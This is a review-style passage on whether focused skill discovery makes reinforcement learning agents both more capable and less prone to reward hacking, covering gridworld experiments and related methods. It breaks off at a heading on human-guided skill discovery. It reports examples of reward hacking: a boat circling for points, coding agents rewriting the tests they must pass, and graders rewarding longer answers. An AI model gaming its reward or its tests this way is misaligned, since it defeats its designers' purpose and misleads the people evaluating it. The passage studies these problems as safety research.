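# Can learning reusable skills make a reinforcement learning agent both more capable and less prone to reward hacking?

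## Skills, reward hacking and the question that joins them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high numerical reward. Agents tend to learn slowly, because a useful result often takes a long sequence of small steps that the agent must first find by chance. They also learn to collect the reward the designer specified, which rarely matches exactly what the designer wanted. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gains reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose.

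A common remedy for slow learning is to have the agent learn reusable behaviours, or skills, before it gets a task. A robot might learn one skill for reaching a doorway and another for picking up a tool. *Focused Skill Discovery* (Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen, 2025) suggests that the right kind of skill might reduce both slow learning and reward hacking. Its experiments used gridworlds, which are small maps of square cells that an agent crosses one cell at a time. The agents were trained on skills that each change one part of the world and leave the rest alone. Agents with these skills learned faster and avoided damage that their reward did not penalise.

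In their closing paragraph, the three researchers call it plausible that, "in some cases", this kind of skill discovery "could be guaranteed" to improve an agent's capabilities and mitigate reward hacking together. They offer no theorem and do not say which cases they mean. The remark appears among suggestions for future work, next to plans for larger environments. Both gains had appeared in experiments, but nobody had yet stated the conjecture precisely. The conjecture is also surprising, since one would expect an agent that is better at getting reward to be better at reward hacking.

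### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model of such an agent is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$. The agent takes an action $a$, the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$, and the agent receives a reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule of conduct: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for a policy with a high expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

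$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, a reward of 1 on the tenth step adds $0.9^9$, or about 0.39, to the return.

An environment's primitive actions are its single-step actions. In a gridworld, these are moves of one cell up, down, left or right, and for a robot they might be the torques at its joints.

The state is often a list of separate items, called state variables. ForageWorld, one of the gridworlds that Colaço Carr and colleagues built, has six: the agent's position, the amounts it has collected of two resources, and whether each of three delicate plants is still standing. Walking over a plant destroys it permanently. The designer supplies this list, and the idea of a skill that changes "one part of the world" makes sense only relative to it.

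### What a skill is

The standard definition comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, who used the word "option" for what most later authors call a skill. A skill has three parts:

- an initiation set $\mathcal{I}$, the states in which the skill may start;
- a policy $\pi$, which picks primitive actions while the skill runs;
- a termination condition $\beta$, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

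Their example is a skill for opening a door. It can start wherever there is a door, its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the skill ends when the door is open. A primitive action also fits the definition, as a skill that always lasts one step.

A policy called the controller chooses among skills the way an ordinary policy chooses among actions. Sutton and colleagues illustrated this with a gridworld of four rooms joined by narrow hallways. An action moves the agent in the intended direction two times in three, and otherwise in one of the other directions. Each room has two skills, one for each of its exits. Suppose the agent is in the upper-left room and the goal is in a hallway on the far side of the map. The controller picks the skill that leads to the eastern exit. That skill's policy then chooses each move, correcting for any in the wrong direction, until the agent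 reaches the hallway and the skill ends. The controller chooses again only when a skill ends, so it makes just a few decisions over a journey of many moves.

The saving is clear in planning. The planner sweeps the map repeatedly, updating each state's estimated value from the estimates for the states that can follow it, so correct values spread outward from the goal. With primitive actions, they spread one cell per sweep. With the eight hallway skills, every state in the rooms next to the goal had an accurate value after one sweep, and every state on the map did after two. Sutton and colleagues also proved that a controller with a fixed set of skills faces a semi-Markov decision process, a well-understood kind of decision problem in which actions take varying amounts of time, so standard learning and planning methods still apply.

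They acknowledged that a goal in a hallway is a favourable case. When they moved it to the middle of a room, planning with the hallway skills alone could never fully solve the task, because those skills stop only at hallways, so the planner also needed the primitive actions. In the learning experiments, agents with skills reached the goal much sooner, even in their first episode, but when the goal was mid-room, the agent with only hallway skills did worse than the others in the long run.

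A controller that can act only through its skills is limited to behaviours it can build by combining them. This is a drawback if the agent needs to stand in the middle of a room and no combination of its skills gets it there. But the same limit could reduce reward hacking, provided that the behaviours it rules out are the harmful ones.

### How an agent learns skills without a task

Sutton and colleagues wrote the hallway skills by hand. Skill discovery methods aim to have the agent build its own skills. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the general problem as constructing all three parts of every skill. In practice many methods let a skill start anywhere, stop it after a fixed number of steps, and learn only its policy.

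The unsupervised version of the problem starts without a task or a task reward, so training has two phases. In the reward-free phase, the method gives each skill a label $z$ and its own reward, defined by the method, which the skill's policy learns to maximise. In the second phase, the task reward is available and a controller learns to use the finished skills. The kind of skills learned depends on the reward the method defines. Colaço Carr and colleagues started from three such rewards.

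Variational intrinsic control, or VIC, is the oldest of them. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, began from the thought that two skills which always end in the same place are really one skill. They therefore looked for skills with high mutual information between the skill and the final state, which measures how much an observer learns about which skill ran by seeing where the agent ended up. Computing this exactly is hard. VIC trains a second model alongside the skills, a discriminator $q$, which sees the start state $s_0$ and the end state $s_T$ and guesses the skill. The skill's reward is

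$$r_{\text{VIC}} = \log q(z \mid s_0, s_T) - \log p(z \mid s_0),$$

where $p$ is the probability of choosing that skill to begin with. The average of this reward never exceeds the true mutual information, so raising it pushes up a floor under the quantity of interest.

Gregor and colleagues tested VIC on a gridworld with 30 equally likely skills. The reward is close to $\log 30$, about 3.4, when the discriminator assigns nearly all the probability to the right skill. It is zero when the discriminator assigns equal probability to all 30, and strongly negative when it assigns nearly all the probability to a wrong one. A skill therefore gets a high reward only if it reliably ends in states that the other 29 seldom reach. After training, the skills had spread out, each ending in its own small area of the grid.

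"Diversity is all you need", or DIAYN, applies the same test at every step. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, used the reward

$$r_{\text{DIAYN}} = \log q(z \mid s_t) - \log p(z),$$

in which the discriminator sees the current state $s_t$, so the agent gets a signal throughout and need not wait for the end. They also held $p$ fixed. In VIC the agent may learn $p$ as well, and Eysenbach and colleagues found that it then came to sample a few already diverse skills, which got all the practice, while the rest withered. Their other addition is a bonus for acting randomly. A skill that behaves randomly and still stays recognisable has to keep well away from the territory of other skills. On a simulated two-legged runner the method produced running forwards and backwards at several speeds, flips, and falling over, all without a task reward. DIAYN encourages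 skills that an observer can recognise from the states they visit along the way.

An agent can make its skills recognisable with very little movement. In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) showed that a simulated four-legged robot trained with a version of DIAYN with continuous skill labels learned to strike different poses on the spot. Mutual information does not depend on scale, so the discriminator can identify a skill from a small difference in joint angles as well as from a walk across the room, and the small difference is much easier to learn.

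Their alternative, LSD, comes from taking the VIC objective apart. Let $\phi$ be a learned map from states to points in the same space as the skill labels, and let $\Delta = \phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0)$ be the agent's displacement in that space. With a Gaussian discriminator centred on $\Delta$, and up to a constant, the VIC objective is the average of

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z - \Delta \rVert^2 = \Delta \cdot z - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \Delta \rVert^2 + \text{const}.$$

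The term $\Delta \cdot z$ rewards movement in the direction of $z$, and the squared term holds the movement back. Park and colleagues kept only the directional term:

$$r_{\text{LSD}} = \big(\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0)\big) \cdot z, \qquad \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(y) \rVert \le \lVert x - y \rVert \text{ for all states } x, y.$$

The condition on the right, called a Lipschitz constraint, prevents the method from raising the reward without limit by scaling up $\phi$. A large displacement in the learned space therefore requires a displacement at least as large in the real state. LSD encourages skills that travel far, each in its own direction.

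*COLLIE* (2026) also warns that mutual information alone may produce static behaviour, and lists distance-based objectives among the remedies. One of these, METRA, measures the distance between two states by the time it takes to get from one to the other, and it scales to learning locomotion from raw images. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) describes an agent, Wayfarer, that does not separate learning skills from using them on a task. Its choices on the task affect the experience from which it learns its skills.

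All three formulas treat the state as a whole. In ForageWorld, none of them penalises a skill for trampling a plant on its way to a resource. VIC may even reward the damage, since a broken plant is a lasting mark that can help the discriminator identify the skill. Colaço Carr and colleagues call such damage a side effect. They give each skill one or more target variables and count its side effects as the expected number of other variables that differ between the skill's start and end. Damage that the skill repairs before it ends is therefore not counted.

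### Proxy rewards and two ways they go wrong

The true reward expresses what the designer wants. The agent trains on a proxy reward, which the designer could write down or measure. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward.

The example that made the problem famous comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people take the aim of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would go with good racing and trained an agent on the score. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way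 along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

Ten years after that video game example, most of the concern is about language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) documents answers that grow longer because graders favour length, and coding agents that rewrite the tests they are supposed to pass. It defines reward hacking as training that shifts an agent towards outputs that score higher on the proxy and worse on the true objective, as happened in the boat race. Some authors use "specification gaming" for the broader habit of satisfying the letter of a goal but missing its purpose. Skills matter here because whether a particular proxy can be hacked depends partly on which policies are available to the agent.

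Proxies can fail in more than one way, and the difference matters for skills. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes an objective that ignores part of the environment from one that an agent can game. In its example of the first, a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, so it will probably knock over a vase that stands in the way. In its example of the second, a cleaning robot earns reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision. The paper calls the first problem "negative side effects" and reserves "reward hacking" for the second, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) makes the same distinction. Colaço Carr and colleagues use "reward hacking" for both.

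State variables make the distinction more precise. A proxy that leaves out some variables merely omits something if it agrees with the true reward whenever those variables stay unchanged. If it disagrees with the true reward even when they are unchanged, it rewards the wrong thing.

ForageWorld is a clear example of a proxy reward that omits something. The true reward is 1 if the agent collects the resources and reaches the far corner with every plant intact. The proxy is the same but ignores plants, so the two rewards are equal as long as no plant changes. An agent that disturbs only what it needs to will therefore do well on the true reward without being told about plants.

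That habit would not have been enough in the boat race. The game's score also leaves something out, progress around the course, but the designer wanted the agent to change that. A boat that left its progress unchanged would have stayed in the lagoon. DeepMind (2020) describes the fault as a reward for hitting targets that changed which policy was optimal. A boat with careful skills might have stopped crashing and catching fire, but it would still have gone round in circles.

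Some real proxies omit part of the goal, some reward the wrong thing, and some fall in between. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives examples of each from traffic control. A city that measures speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets, which the measure omits. High average speed is the wrong thing to reward when the aim is short commutes, because an agent can keep the main road fast by never letting the cars on the ramp join it. A proxy that counts everything relevant but gives carbon emissions too little weight falls in between, because it partly omits them.

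### Three views of the two gains

On the most hopeful view, focused skills make an agent both more capable and less prone to reward hacking because each skill changes only its target. Such a skill is easy to combine with others, because it does not undo their effects, and it is unlikely to break things that the reward omits. Colaço Carr and colleagues hold this view and produce such skills by adding a penalty for side effects to each skill's own reward. They describe the result as a buffer against reward hacking when the task reward is underspecified. This claim fits cases where the reward leaves something out much better than it fits the boat race.

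Others think that people's preferences have to shape the skills. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, observe that unconstrained discovery often produces unsafe or impractical skills, and they use human feedback during discovery to improve diversity and alignment with human values together. They differ from the focused-skill view on how an agent should learn what is harmful. A side-effect penalty treats every change outside the target as bad, whereas people mind some of those changes and welcome others.

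The least hopeful view is that added capability makes hacking worse. Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes brings about catastrophe once it is competent enough, even though simple or random behaviour would have been safe. The paper's remedy is to constrain capability. Neither paper is about skills, which don't fit neatly into this view. Pan and colleagues define an agent's optimisation power as the range of policies it can effectively search. A stock of skills widens that range by making some distant behaviours easy to reach, but also narrows it by ruling out others if the controller can choose only from those skills.

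## The view that focused skills improve an agent and curb reward hacking

Colaço Carr and colleagues argue that focused skills should make an agent more capable because a few of them can be combined to reach many different states. For example, if one skill picks up a wrench and changes nothing else, and another does the same for a hammer, an agent that needs both tools can run the two skills in either order. Focused skills also suit tasks in which some things have to change and others have to stay as they are. The argument for safety is that these skills also avoid changing things that the reward function omits.

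### Focused effects in planning

The claim that focused skills make an agent more capable is older than the claim that they curb reward hacking. In *Efficient Black-Box Planning Using Macro-Actions with Focused Effects*, Allen, Katz and colleagues (2020) studied programs that search for a sequence of actions leading from a start state to a goal. One simple method is to count how many state variables differ from the goal and explore the states with the lowest count first. The count is a good guide only if the program can fix one variable without disturbing the rest. That isn't possible on a Rubik's cube, where a single turn changes 20 of the 48 variables in their simulator, so a cube with a low count may still be many turns from solved.

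They measured the effect on an invented puzzle, a suitcase lock where each action turns a fixed set of dials. With ten dials of two digits each, the correlation between the count and the true distance to the goal was 1.0 when each action turned one dial. It fell to 0.2 when actions turned two dials on average, and to about zero when they turned six.

Allen and colleagues then had a program search for macro-actions (fixed sequences of actions) that change as few variables as possible. With these added, the planner solved every Towers of Hanoi problem, up from 78 percent, and generated about 6,400 states per problem, down from 78,000. Finding the macro-actions took a one-off search of 100,000 steps. On a benchmark called Depot, however, adding macro-actions reduced the share of problems solved from 74 to 60 percent.

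None of this work was about safety, but one of its definitions now matters for safety. Allen and colleagues judged a macro-action by which variables differed when it ended, ignoring any changes that were undone along the way. That is sensible for a puzzle such as a cube, where temporary scrambling does no harm. *Focused Skill Discovery*, which shares an author with the planning paper, measures the side effects of skills in the same way.

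### The reward for a focused skill

Colaço Carr and colleagues call an environment with $N$ state variables a factored Markov decision process and write its state as $s = (s^1, \dots, s^N)$. A focused skill's set of target variables, $\mathcal{V}$, must include at least one of the $N$ variables but not all of them.

Their method takes an existing skill discovery algorithm and changes only the reward that its skills learn from. The new reward for skill $z$ is

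$$r_{\text{focused}}(z, h) = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{V}_z} r_i(z, h^i) \;-\; \ell(h, \mathcal{V}_z^c).$$

Here $h$ is the record of what has happened since the skill started, and $h^i$ is the same record with every state reduced to variable $i$. Each $r_i$ is a copy of the original algorithm's reward, computed only from variable $i$. The last term, $\ell$, penalizes side effects. It is zero if every non-target variable has the value it had at the start, and positive otherwise.

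For VIC, which rewards a skill when a discriminator can guess it from where the agent started and ended, a focused skill with the single target $i$ receives

$$r_{\text{focused-VIC}} = \log q_i(z \mid s_0^i, s_T^i) - \log p(z) - \ell(s_0, s_T, \mathcal{V}_z^c).$$

The discriminator $q_i$ receives only the target variable, so a broken plant no longer helps it identify a skill whose target is the agent's position. This removes the agent's incentive to leave such marks, and the penalty lowers its reward if it causes damage.

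In the experiments, the penalty grows with the size of each change. Let $c_j$ be the change in variable $j$ between the start and the end, divided by the largest change that variable can undergo. Each $c_j$ lies between 0 and 1, and

$$\ell = \lambda \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{j \notin \mathcal{V}_z} c_j^2}.$$

A plant is either intact or destroyed, so destroying one reduces the reward by $\lambda$. The paper gives $\lambda$ for focused VIC as 10 in the main text and 4 in an appendix. Either value outweighs the rest of the reward, which is at most $\log 16$, or about 2.8, with 16 equally likely skills. A skill that destroys a plant therefore ends with a negative reward, however recognisable it is. Standing still would earn more, provided that the discriminator could identify the skill at least as well as by chance.

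The same approach works for DIAYN and for LSD, the method that rewards distance travelled. Focused LSD rewards a skill for moving its target variable far and penalizes it for moving the others. In focused VIC and focused LSD, the penalty depends only on the start and end of the run. Focused DIAYN gives its reward at every step, so at every step it also penalizes the skill for any non-target variable that differs from its starting value.

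### How focused VIC trains its skills

Training consists of many short episodes, all without a task reward. In each one:

1. The agent begins in a start state $s_0$, and the program draws one of the skills at random.
2. The agent follows that skill's policy until it chooses a special "terminate" action or runs out of time. The state at that point is $s_T$.
3. For each target variable of the skill, the discriminator receives the variable's value at the start and at the end, together with the skill's label. It updates its estimate of which skills produce which values.
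4. The program computes the focused reward from the discriminator's estimate and the penalty.
5. The agent adjusts the skill's policy to earn more of this reward.

The published algorithm also has a last step that adjusts how often it draws each skill. Colaço Carr and colleagues left this step out of their experiments and drew all skills equally often.

A ForageWorld skill can target one of the two resources. Early in training, the agent wanders and sometimes happens to collect a unit. If it trampled a plant on the way, the penalty outweighs the gain. It is also penalized if it stops where it found the resource, because its position has changed and is not a target. It does best by walking round the plants, picking up the resource and returning to where it started. The trained skills did return to the start, so the next skill begins from a familiar place with only one variable changed.

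### Why DUSDi allows shared damage

A rival method has nearly the same aim. Hu, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DUSDi, which also gives each state variable its own part of the skill. Their example is a car. If one control changed the speed, the steering and the headlights together, a driver would struggle to switch on the lights while holding the car at the right speed. DUSDi gives each variable $S^i$ a separate skill component $Z^i$, like a dial with a few settings, and the agent can set all the dials at once. Training maximises

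$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(S^i; Z^i) - \lambda\, I(S^{\neg i}; Z^i),$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $S^{\neg i}$ stands for all the variables except $i$. The first term rewards each dial for having a recognisable effect on its own variable. The second penalises it for having a recognisable effect on the others.

Hu and colleagues found that DUSDi does separate the components of a skill, with scores between 0.71 and 0.86 in three environments on a standard disentanglement measure that runs from 0 to 1. Skills with the same components scored below 0.02 when trained on DIAYN's objective. DUSDi also sped up learning on tasks that require controlling several variables at once.

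However, a penalty on mutual information does not necessarily penalize damage. Colaço Carr and colleagues give the example of a robot arm with two state variables, the position of its gripper and whether a nearby cup of coffee has been knocked over. The gripper skills target position. If every one of them knocks over the cup, the cup's state carries no information about which skill ran, so the mutual information between them is zero, and so is DUSDi's penalty.

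With just two gripper skills, chosen equally often, there are three cases:

| Skills that knock over the cup | Mutual information between skill and cup | Average penalty for focused skills |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| One of the two | $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ | $\lambda / 2$ |
| Both | 0 | $\lambda$ |

An agent in the middle row can bring DUSDi's penalty down to zero by sparing the cup every time or by knocking it over every time, so the penalty gives it no reason to prefer sparing the cup. Knocking it over may even be easier, particularly where the variables are entangled, so that a change in one tends to come with a change in another. If collecting a treasure always makes the agent muddy, then mud is evidence that the treasure skill ran. One way to make mud less informative is for the other skills to make the agent muddy too.

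Hu and colleagues wanted skills that are easy to control, which only requires that changing one component of a skill makes no difference to the other variables. They deliberately kept the penalty weak ($\lambda = 0.1$) because some variables can only change together. For example, a robot may have to move one object to use it on another. Colaço Carr and colleagues tried values up to 0.5 and retuned the penalty in the two environments where damage was possible, but the skills did no better, so the weak penalty doesn't seem to explain any damage that DUSDi skills do.

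### Three gridworlds and their targets

The experiments used three gridworlds. FourRooms has the map that Sutton and colleagues used for their hallway skills, with a tool added in each room. ForageWorld has the two resources and the three delicate plants. MudWorld has a treasure, a patch of mud and a puddle. The agent must get muddy to reach the treasure. While muddy, it dirties the clean cells it crosses, and only the puddle cleans it. In all three gridworlds, one move in ten goes in a direction the agent did not choose.

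| | FourRooms | ForageWorld | MudWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | position, four tools | position, two resources, three plants | position, treasure, whether the agent is muddy, number of muddy cells |
| Skills by target | 8 for position, 2 for each tool | 12 for position, 2 for each resource | 14 for position, 2 for the treasure |
| Never a target | none | plants | agent's muddiness, number of muddy cells |
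| True task: reach the far corner and | collect all four tools | collect two units of each resource and destroy no plant | collect the treasure and leave fewer than five muddy cells |
| What the proxy omits | no proxy tested | plants | number of muddy cells |

Each agent had 16 skills, and each focused skill had exactly one target. A skill could run for up to 40 steps in FourRooms and up to 20 in the other two. The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate estimate of future reward for every action in every state and updates the relevant estimate after each move. This works only when there are few enough states to list. After skill discovery, a controller learned the task from a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Colaço Carr and colleagues trained each kind of agent 50 times.

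The researchers compared agents with eight kinds of skills: ordinary VIC, DIAYN and LSD skills, focused versions of all three, and DUSDi versions of VIC and DIAYN. LSD has no DUSDi version because it doesn't use mutual information. The tuning was fair to the rival methods, since they chose most of the learning settings to suit the ordinary algorithms and reused them for the focused and DUSDi versions. They chose the strength of the focused penalty using FourRooms, which has no plants or mud to protect.

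The choice of targets deserves more attention than the paper gives it. No skill targeted plants in ForageWorld or mud in MudWorld. The researchers, not the algorithm, decided that the agent should learn to control its position and the valuable objects, and that everything else was background.

Suppose the agent had instead learned two skills for every variable. A plant starts intact and can change only by being destroyed, so a discriminator could tell two plant skills apart only if one of them destroyed the plant. The agent would then have a skill for causing damage that the true reward penalizes. In ForageWorld this might do little harm, because destroying a plant earns no proxy reward and using the skill would waste time. The harm would be greater in environments where the damage increased the proxy reward, for instance if trampling a plant opened a shorter route.

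The choice of targets also gives the agent information about the task. In FourRooms, the skills target tools, and the later task is to collect tools. Agents with ordinary VIC, DIAYN or LSD skills don't get this information, so comparing focused skills with them doesn't separate the benefit of knowing which variables matter from the benefit of leaving the others alone. DUSDi agents had the same division of targets, so comparing focused skills with DUSDi skills is a better test of the side-effect penalty.

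### Gains in coverage and learning

The researchers first measured how much of FourRooms an agent can reach with a set of skills. They ran every possible sequence of a given number of skills and calculated the share of all states in which at least one sequence ended. They repeated this for longer sequences, took the area under the resulting curve, and averaged it over ten random start states.

| | Ordinary skills | Focused skills | Gain |
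|---|---|---|---|
| VIC | 0.35 | 1.86 | 5.3 times |
| DIAYN | 0.62 | 1.69 | 2.7 times |
| LSD | 0.61 | 1.84 | 3.0 times |

This kind of skill suits FourRooms. The agent holds all four tools in one sixteenth of the states, and it must visit all four rooms to collect them. With a skill for each tool, it needs four skill runs, whereas with ordinary skills it has to come across the tools on the way to somewhere else.

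DUSDi skills covered about as much of the map as focused ones, so the gain in coverage seems to come from having a skill for each tool, which both methods provide, and not from the stricter penalty. The measure also counts skill runs, not steps. A focused skill that fetches a tool and walks back may use more steps than an ordinary skill that doesn't return, so the advantage per step could be smaller than the advantage per run.

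When the controllers trained on the true reward, agents with ordinary skills failed at all three tasks. In FourRooms, focused and DUSDi agents did about equally well, and the result was much the same with 8 skills and with 24. In ForageWorld, where success requires intact plants, focused skills did clearly better than DUSDi skills. In MudWorld, only the agents with focused skills could do the task.

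Here the side-effect penalty improved capability as well as safety. If every skill that fetches a resource tramples a plant on the way, the agent cannot succeed at a task that forbids trampling, even when the reward penalizes trampling. This happened in the sampled paths of the DUSDi skills, where resource skills damaged nearby plants and treasure skills ended without a wash in the puddle.

These experiments all compare agents with different skills. None includes an agent that has no skills and learns from single moves alone, so the experiments show that focused skills beat other discovered skills, but not how much an agent gains from having skills at all.

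### When the reward leaves out the damage

To test for reward hacking, the researchers trained the controllers on a proxy reward. In ForageWorld, the proxy was the reward that ignores plants. In MudWorld, it rewarded the agent for reaching the corner clean and with the treasure, no matter how many cells it had dirtied. The researchers kept the settings from the previous experiment and tracked both the proxy and true returns.

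Agents with focused skills did well on both the proxy and true returns, in both environments and with the focused versions of VIC, DIAYN and LSD. Agents with ordinary or DUSDi skills raised their proxy return at the expense of the true return. The proxy gave none of the controllers an incentive to avoid damaging plants, so the agents that avoided it must have done so because of their skills. Skill discovery had penalised this damage before any task was introduced, so the controller could build a high-scoring route only from skills that avoided it.

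MudWorld is the harder case because some damage is unavoidable. A treasure skill has to cross the mud, and it dirties more cells on its way to the puddle. The paper's formal definition measures side effects by how many variables changed, and "number of muddy cells" is a single variable, so ten muddy cells count the same as one. The penalty used in training, however, grows with the number of muddy cells, so a skill gets more reward by taking a shorter muddy path. The skills stayed within the task's limit of four muddy cells.

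The researchers also varied the strength of the penalty in MudWorld, again with 50 runs per setting. Agents generally did better as the penalty grew, but slightly worse once it was too large. With no penalty, they could not do the task, even though each of their skills still targeted a single variable. Focused skills alone were therefore not enough in MudWorld. The paper has no matching test in ForageWorld, where the harm is simpler. It also has no test of a side-effect penalty on an agent without skills, the approach taken in most earlier work on side effects.

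### Whether the controller could take single steps

The proxy results should be read differently if the controller could choose single moves as well as skills. With single moves, it could walk straight over a plant however careful its skills were. The formal setup allows them, since Colaço Carr and colleagues describe an agent that learns a policy "over its actions and skills". But they mention only a policy for selecting skills when they describe the experiments, and they never state outright whether single moves were available.

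Single actions were apparently not available to the controller. In FourRooms an agent had up to 320 steps and selected "at least 8 skills per episode", which is 320 divided by the 40-step limit on a skill. In the other two environments it had 60 steps and selected at least three skills, each limited to 20 steps. A controller that could take single actions could fill an episode without choosing any skill, so it would have no such minimum. Hu and colleagues also confined their controller to skills, but Allen and colleagues, in their planning work, kept single actions available so that the planner could still reach every state.

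If the controller could act only through skills, the protection was demonstrated under that restriction. But the restriction can't fully explain the protection, because agents with ordinary and DUSDi skills were presumably restricted in the same way and still did the damage.

### Harms outside the tests

Both proxies failed because they left something out. The paper's introduction makes a broader claim, that focused skills limit the pursuit of other objectives when the reward is "misspecified", but neither test used a proxy that rewarded the wrong thing. If the ForageWorld proxy had rewarded collecting far more of a resource than the designer wanted, a focused resource skill would have been an efficient way to over-collect, and the penalty would not have applied because the resource is the skill's target.

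The tests also involved only lasting harm. A trampled plant is still missing when the skill ends, and the paper describes no way of cleaning a muddy cell. Other harms don't show in the final state. For example, a hospital robot might unplug a monitor to use the socket and plug it in again before its skill ends. Every variable is then back at its starting value, so the skill has no side effects under the paper's definition, and focused VIC and focused LSD would not penalize it. Focused DIAYN would penalize the minutes in which the monitor was off, which makes it the better choice for such harms, although the experiments don't test this.

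The penalty also applies to beneficial changes. It is measured against the state of the world when each skill began, so damage done by an earlier skill becomes part of the next skill's starting point. A later skill that repaired the damage would be penalized for changing a variable that is not its target. In MudWorld, a position skill that starts with a muddy agent is penalized if the agent passes through the puddle and comes out clean, so the treasure skill has to do its own cleaning up.

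A more basic limit is that the penalty protects a plant only if the designer's list of state variables includes it. A designer who forgot about plants would leave them out of both the reward and the list, and an agent using focused skills would trample them as readily as one using any other skills. The method helps in the narrower case where the designer knows that plants exist but doesn't specify how much they matter. That case may well be common, since listing the objects in a room is easier than putting a value on every possible change to them, and many simulators already provide such a list.

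When only camera images are available, a program has to find the variables first. Hu and colleagues did this in one simulated environment with small images by training a network to pick out the separate objects. DUSDi then learned about as well as it did from the true variables. Colaço Carr and colleagues hope to extend their method to other descriptions of the state. They are also confident that it will work in larger environments, because the algorithms it modifies do. That is a fair reason to expect recognisable skills in larger environments. It is a weaker reason to expect the penalty to work there, because the penalty would have to account for many more variables, some of which change regardless of what the agent does.

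### Work since 2025

Related methods have been used on real robots, though with other aims. *SLAC* (2025) uses the DUSDi objective to learn skills in simulation before a robot learns tasks in the real world. Its state variables come from the simulator or are defined by hand.

Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, taught a four-legged robot separate skills for different parts of its state, such as position and orientation. The robot learned in simulation, then walked, ducked and turned in the real world without further training. Its skills sometimes conflicted, since a robot cannot stand still and move forward at once, so the researchers added weights that set which part of the state takes priority.

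Cathomen and colleagues also found that dividing up the state did not by itself make the robot safe to run. Rewards for diversity don't measure whether a movement is stable or will strain the motors, so they added a hand-written reward for a steady posture and penalties for high joint speeds and forces. These protect the robot's own body, whereas the penalty in the gridworlds protects the surroundings. But they show that some harms don't appear as a change in a listed variable, and a designer who wants to prevent those harms has to address them separately.

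Neither project tested whether its skills reduce reward hacking, and there seems to be no published replication of the gridworld results. As of May 2026, Colaço Carr's publication list (2026) includes no follow-up on focused skills. Its two newest entries, a conference paper and a master's thesis, are about agents that learn from human preferences.

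## The view that skills are safer when people's preferences shape them

A side-effect penalty can score wiping up a spill no better than causing one. Hussonnois and colleagues argue that human judgement must guide the agent while it is still learning its skills, because discovery methods reward any behaviour with a recognisable effect, whether or not anyone would want it. Their example is a humanoid robot that could deliver a glass of water in its hand or on its back. The glass arrives either way, so nothing in a discovery method favours the hand.

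On this view, human judgement could make the agent more capable as well as safer by steering it away from unsafe or impractical skills early. In a complex environment, such skills can far outnumber useful ones, and the agent wastes any practice it spends on them.

Human judgement can also guide skill learning through expert demonstrations or safety rules written in advance, but Hussonnois and colleagues see drawbacks in both. Demonstrations are expensive, and a small number of them narrows the range of skills. Rules cover only the dangers that the designer foresaw. The researchers prefer to have a person compare examples of the agent's behaviour during training, who can then respond to dangers as they appear.

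### From comparisons to a reward

Their method, Human-aligned Skill Discovery or HaSD, presents the person with two short stretches of behaviour, $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, and asks which is better. A neural network then learns a reward $\hat r(s,a)$ that fits the answers. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, in which the probability of each answer depends on the total learned reward of the two stretches:

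$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

The model predicts a 50 percent chance that the person prefers the first stretch if the two totals are equal, and an 88 percent chance if the first total is higher by 2. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to make the person's answers as probable as possible.

The skills learn from a weighted sum of this reward and the step-by-step form of the LSD reward, which encourages each skill to travel far in its own direction $z$:

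$$r_{\text{HaSD}} = \alpha\, \hat r(s,a) + \big(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\big) \cdot z.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary LSD. A larger $\alpha$ produces skills that people like better but that vary less. Training starts with $\alpha$ at zero, because an untrained agent does little worth comparing, and later switches to a fixed value, 0.2 in most of the experiments. The person keeps answering new questions during training, so the learned reward can take account of behaviour that emerges later.

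The comparisons cover the route the agent takes as well as where it ends up. An earlier method by Hussonnois and colleagues used preferences only to identify good places for skills to reach, and the agent sometimes reached them by a bad route.

### Hazards that the task reward omits

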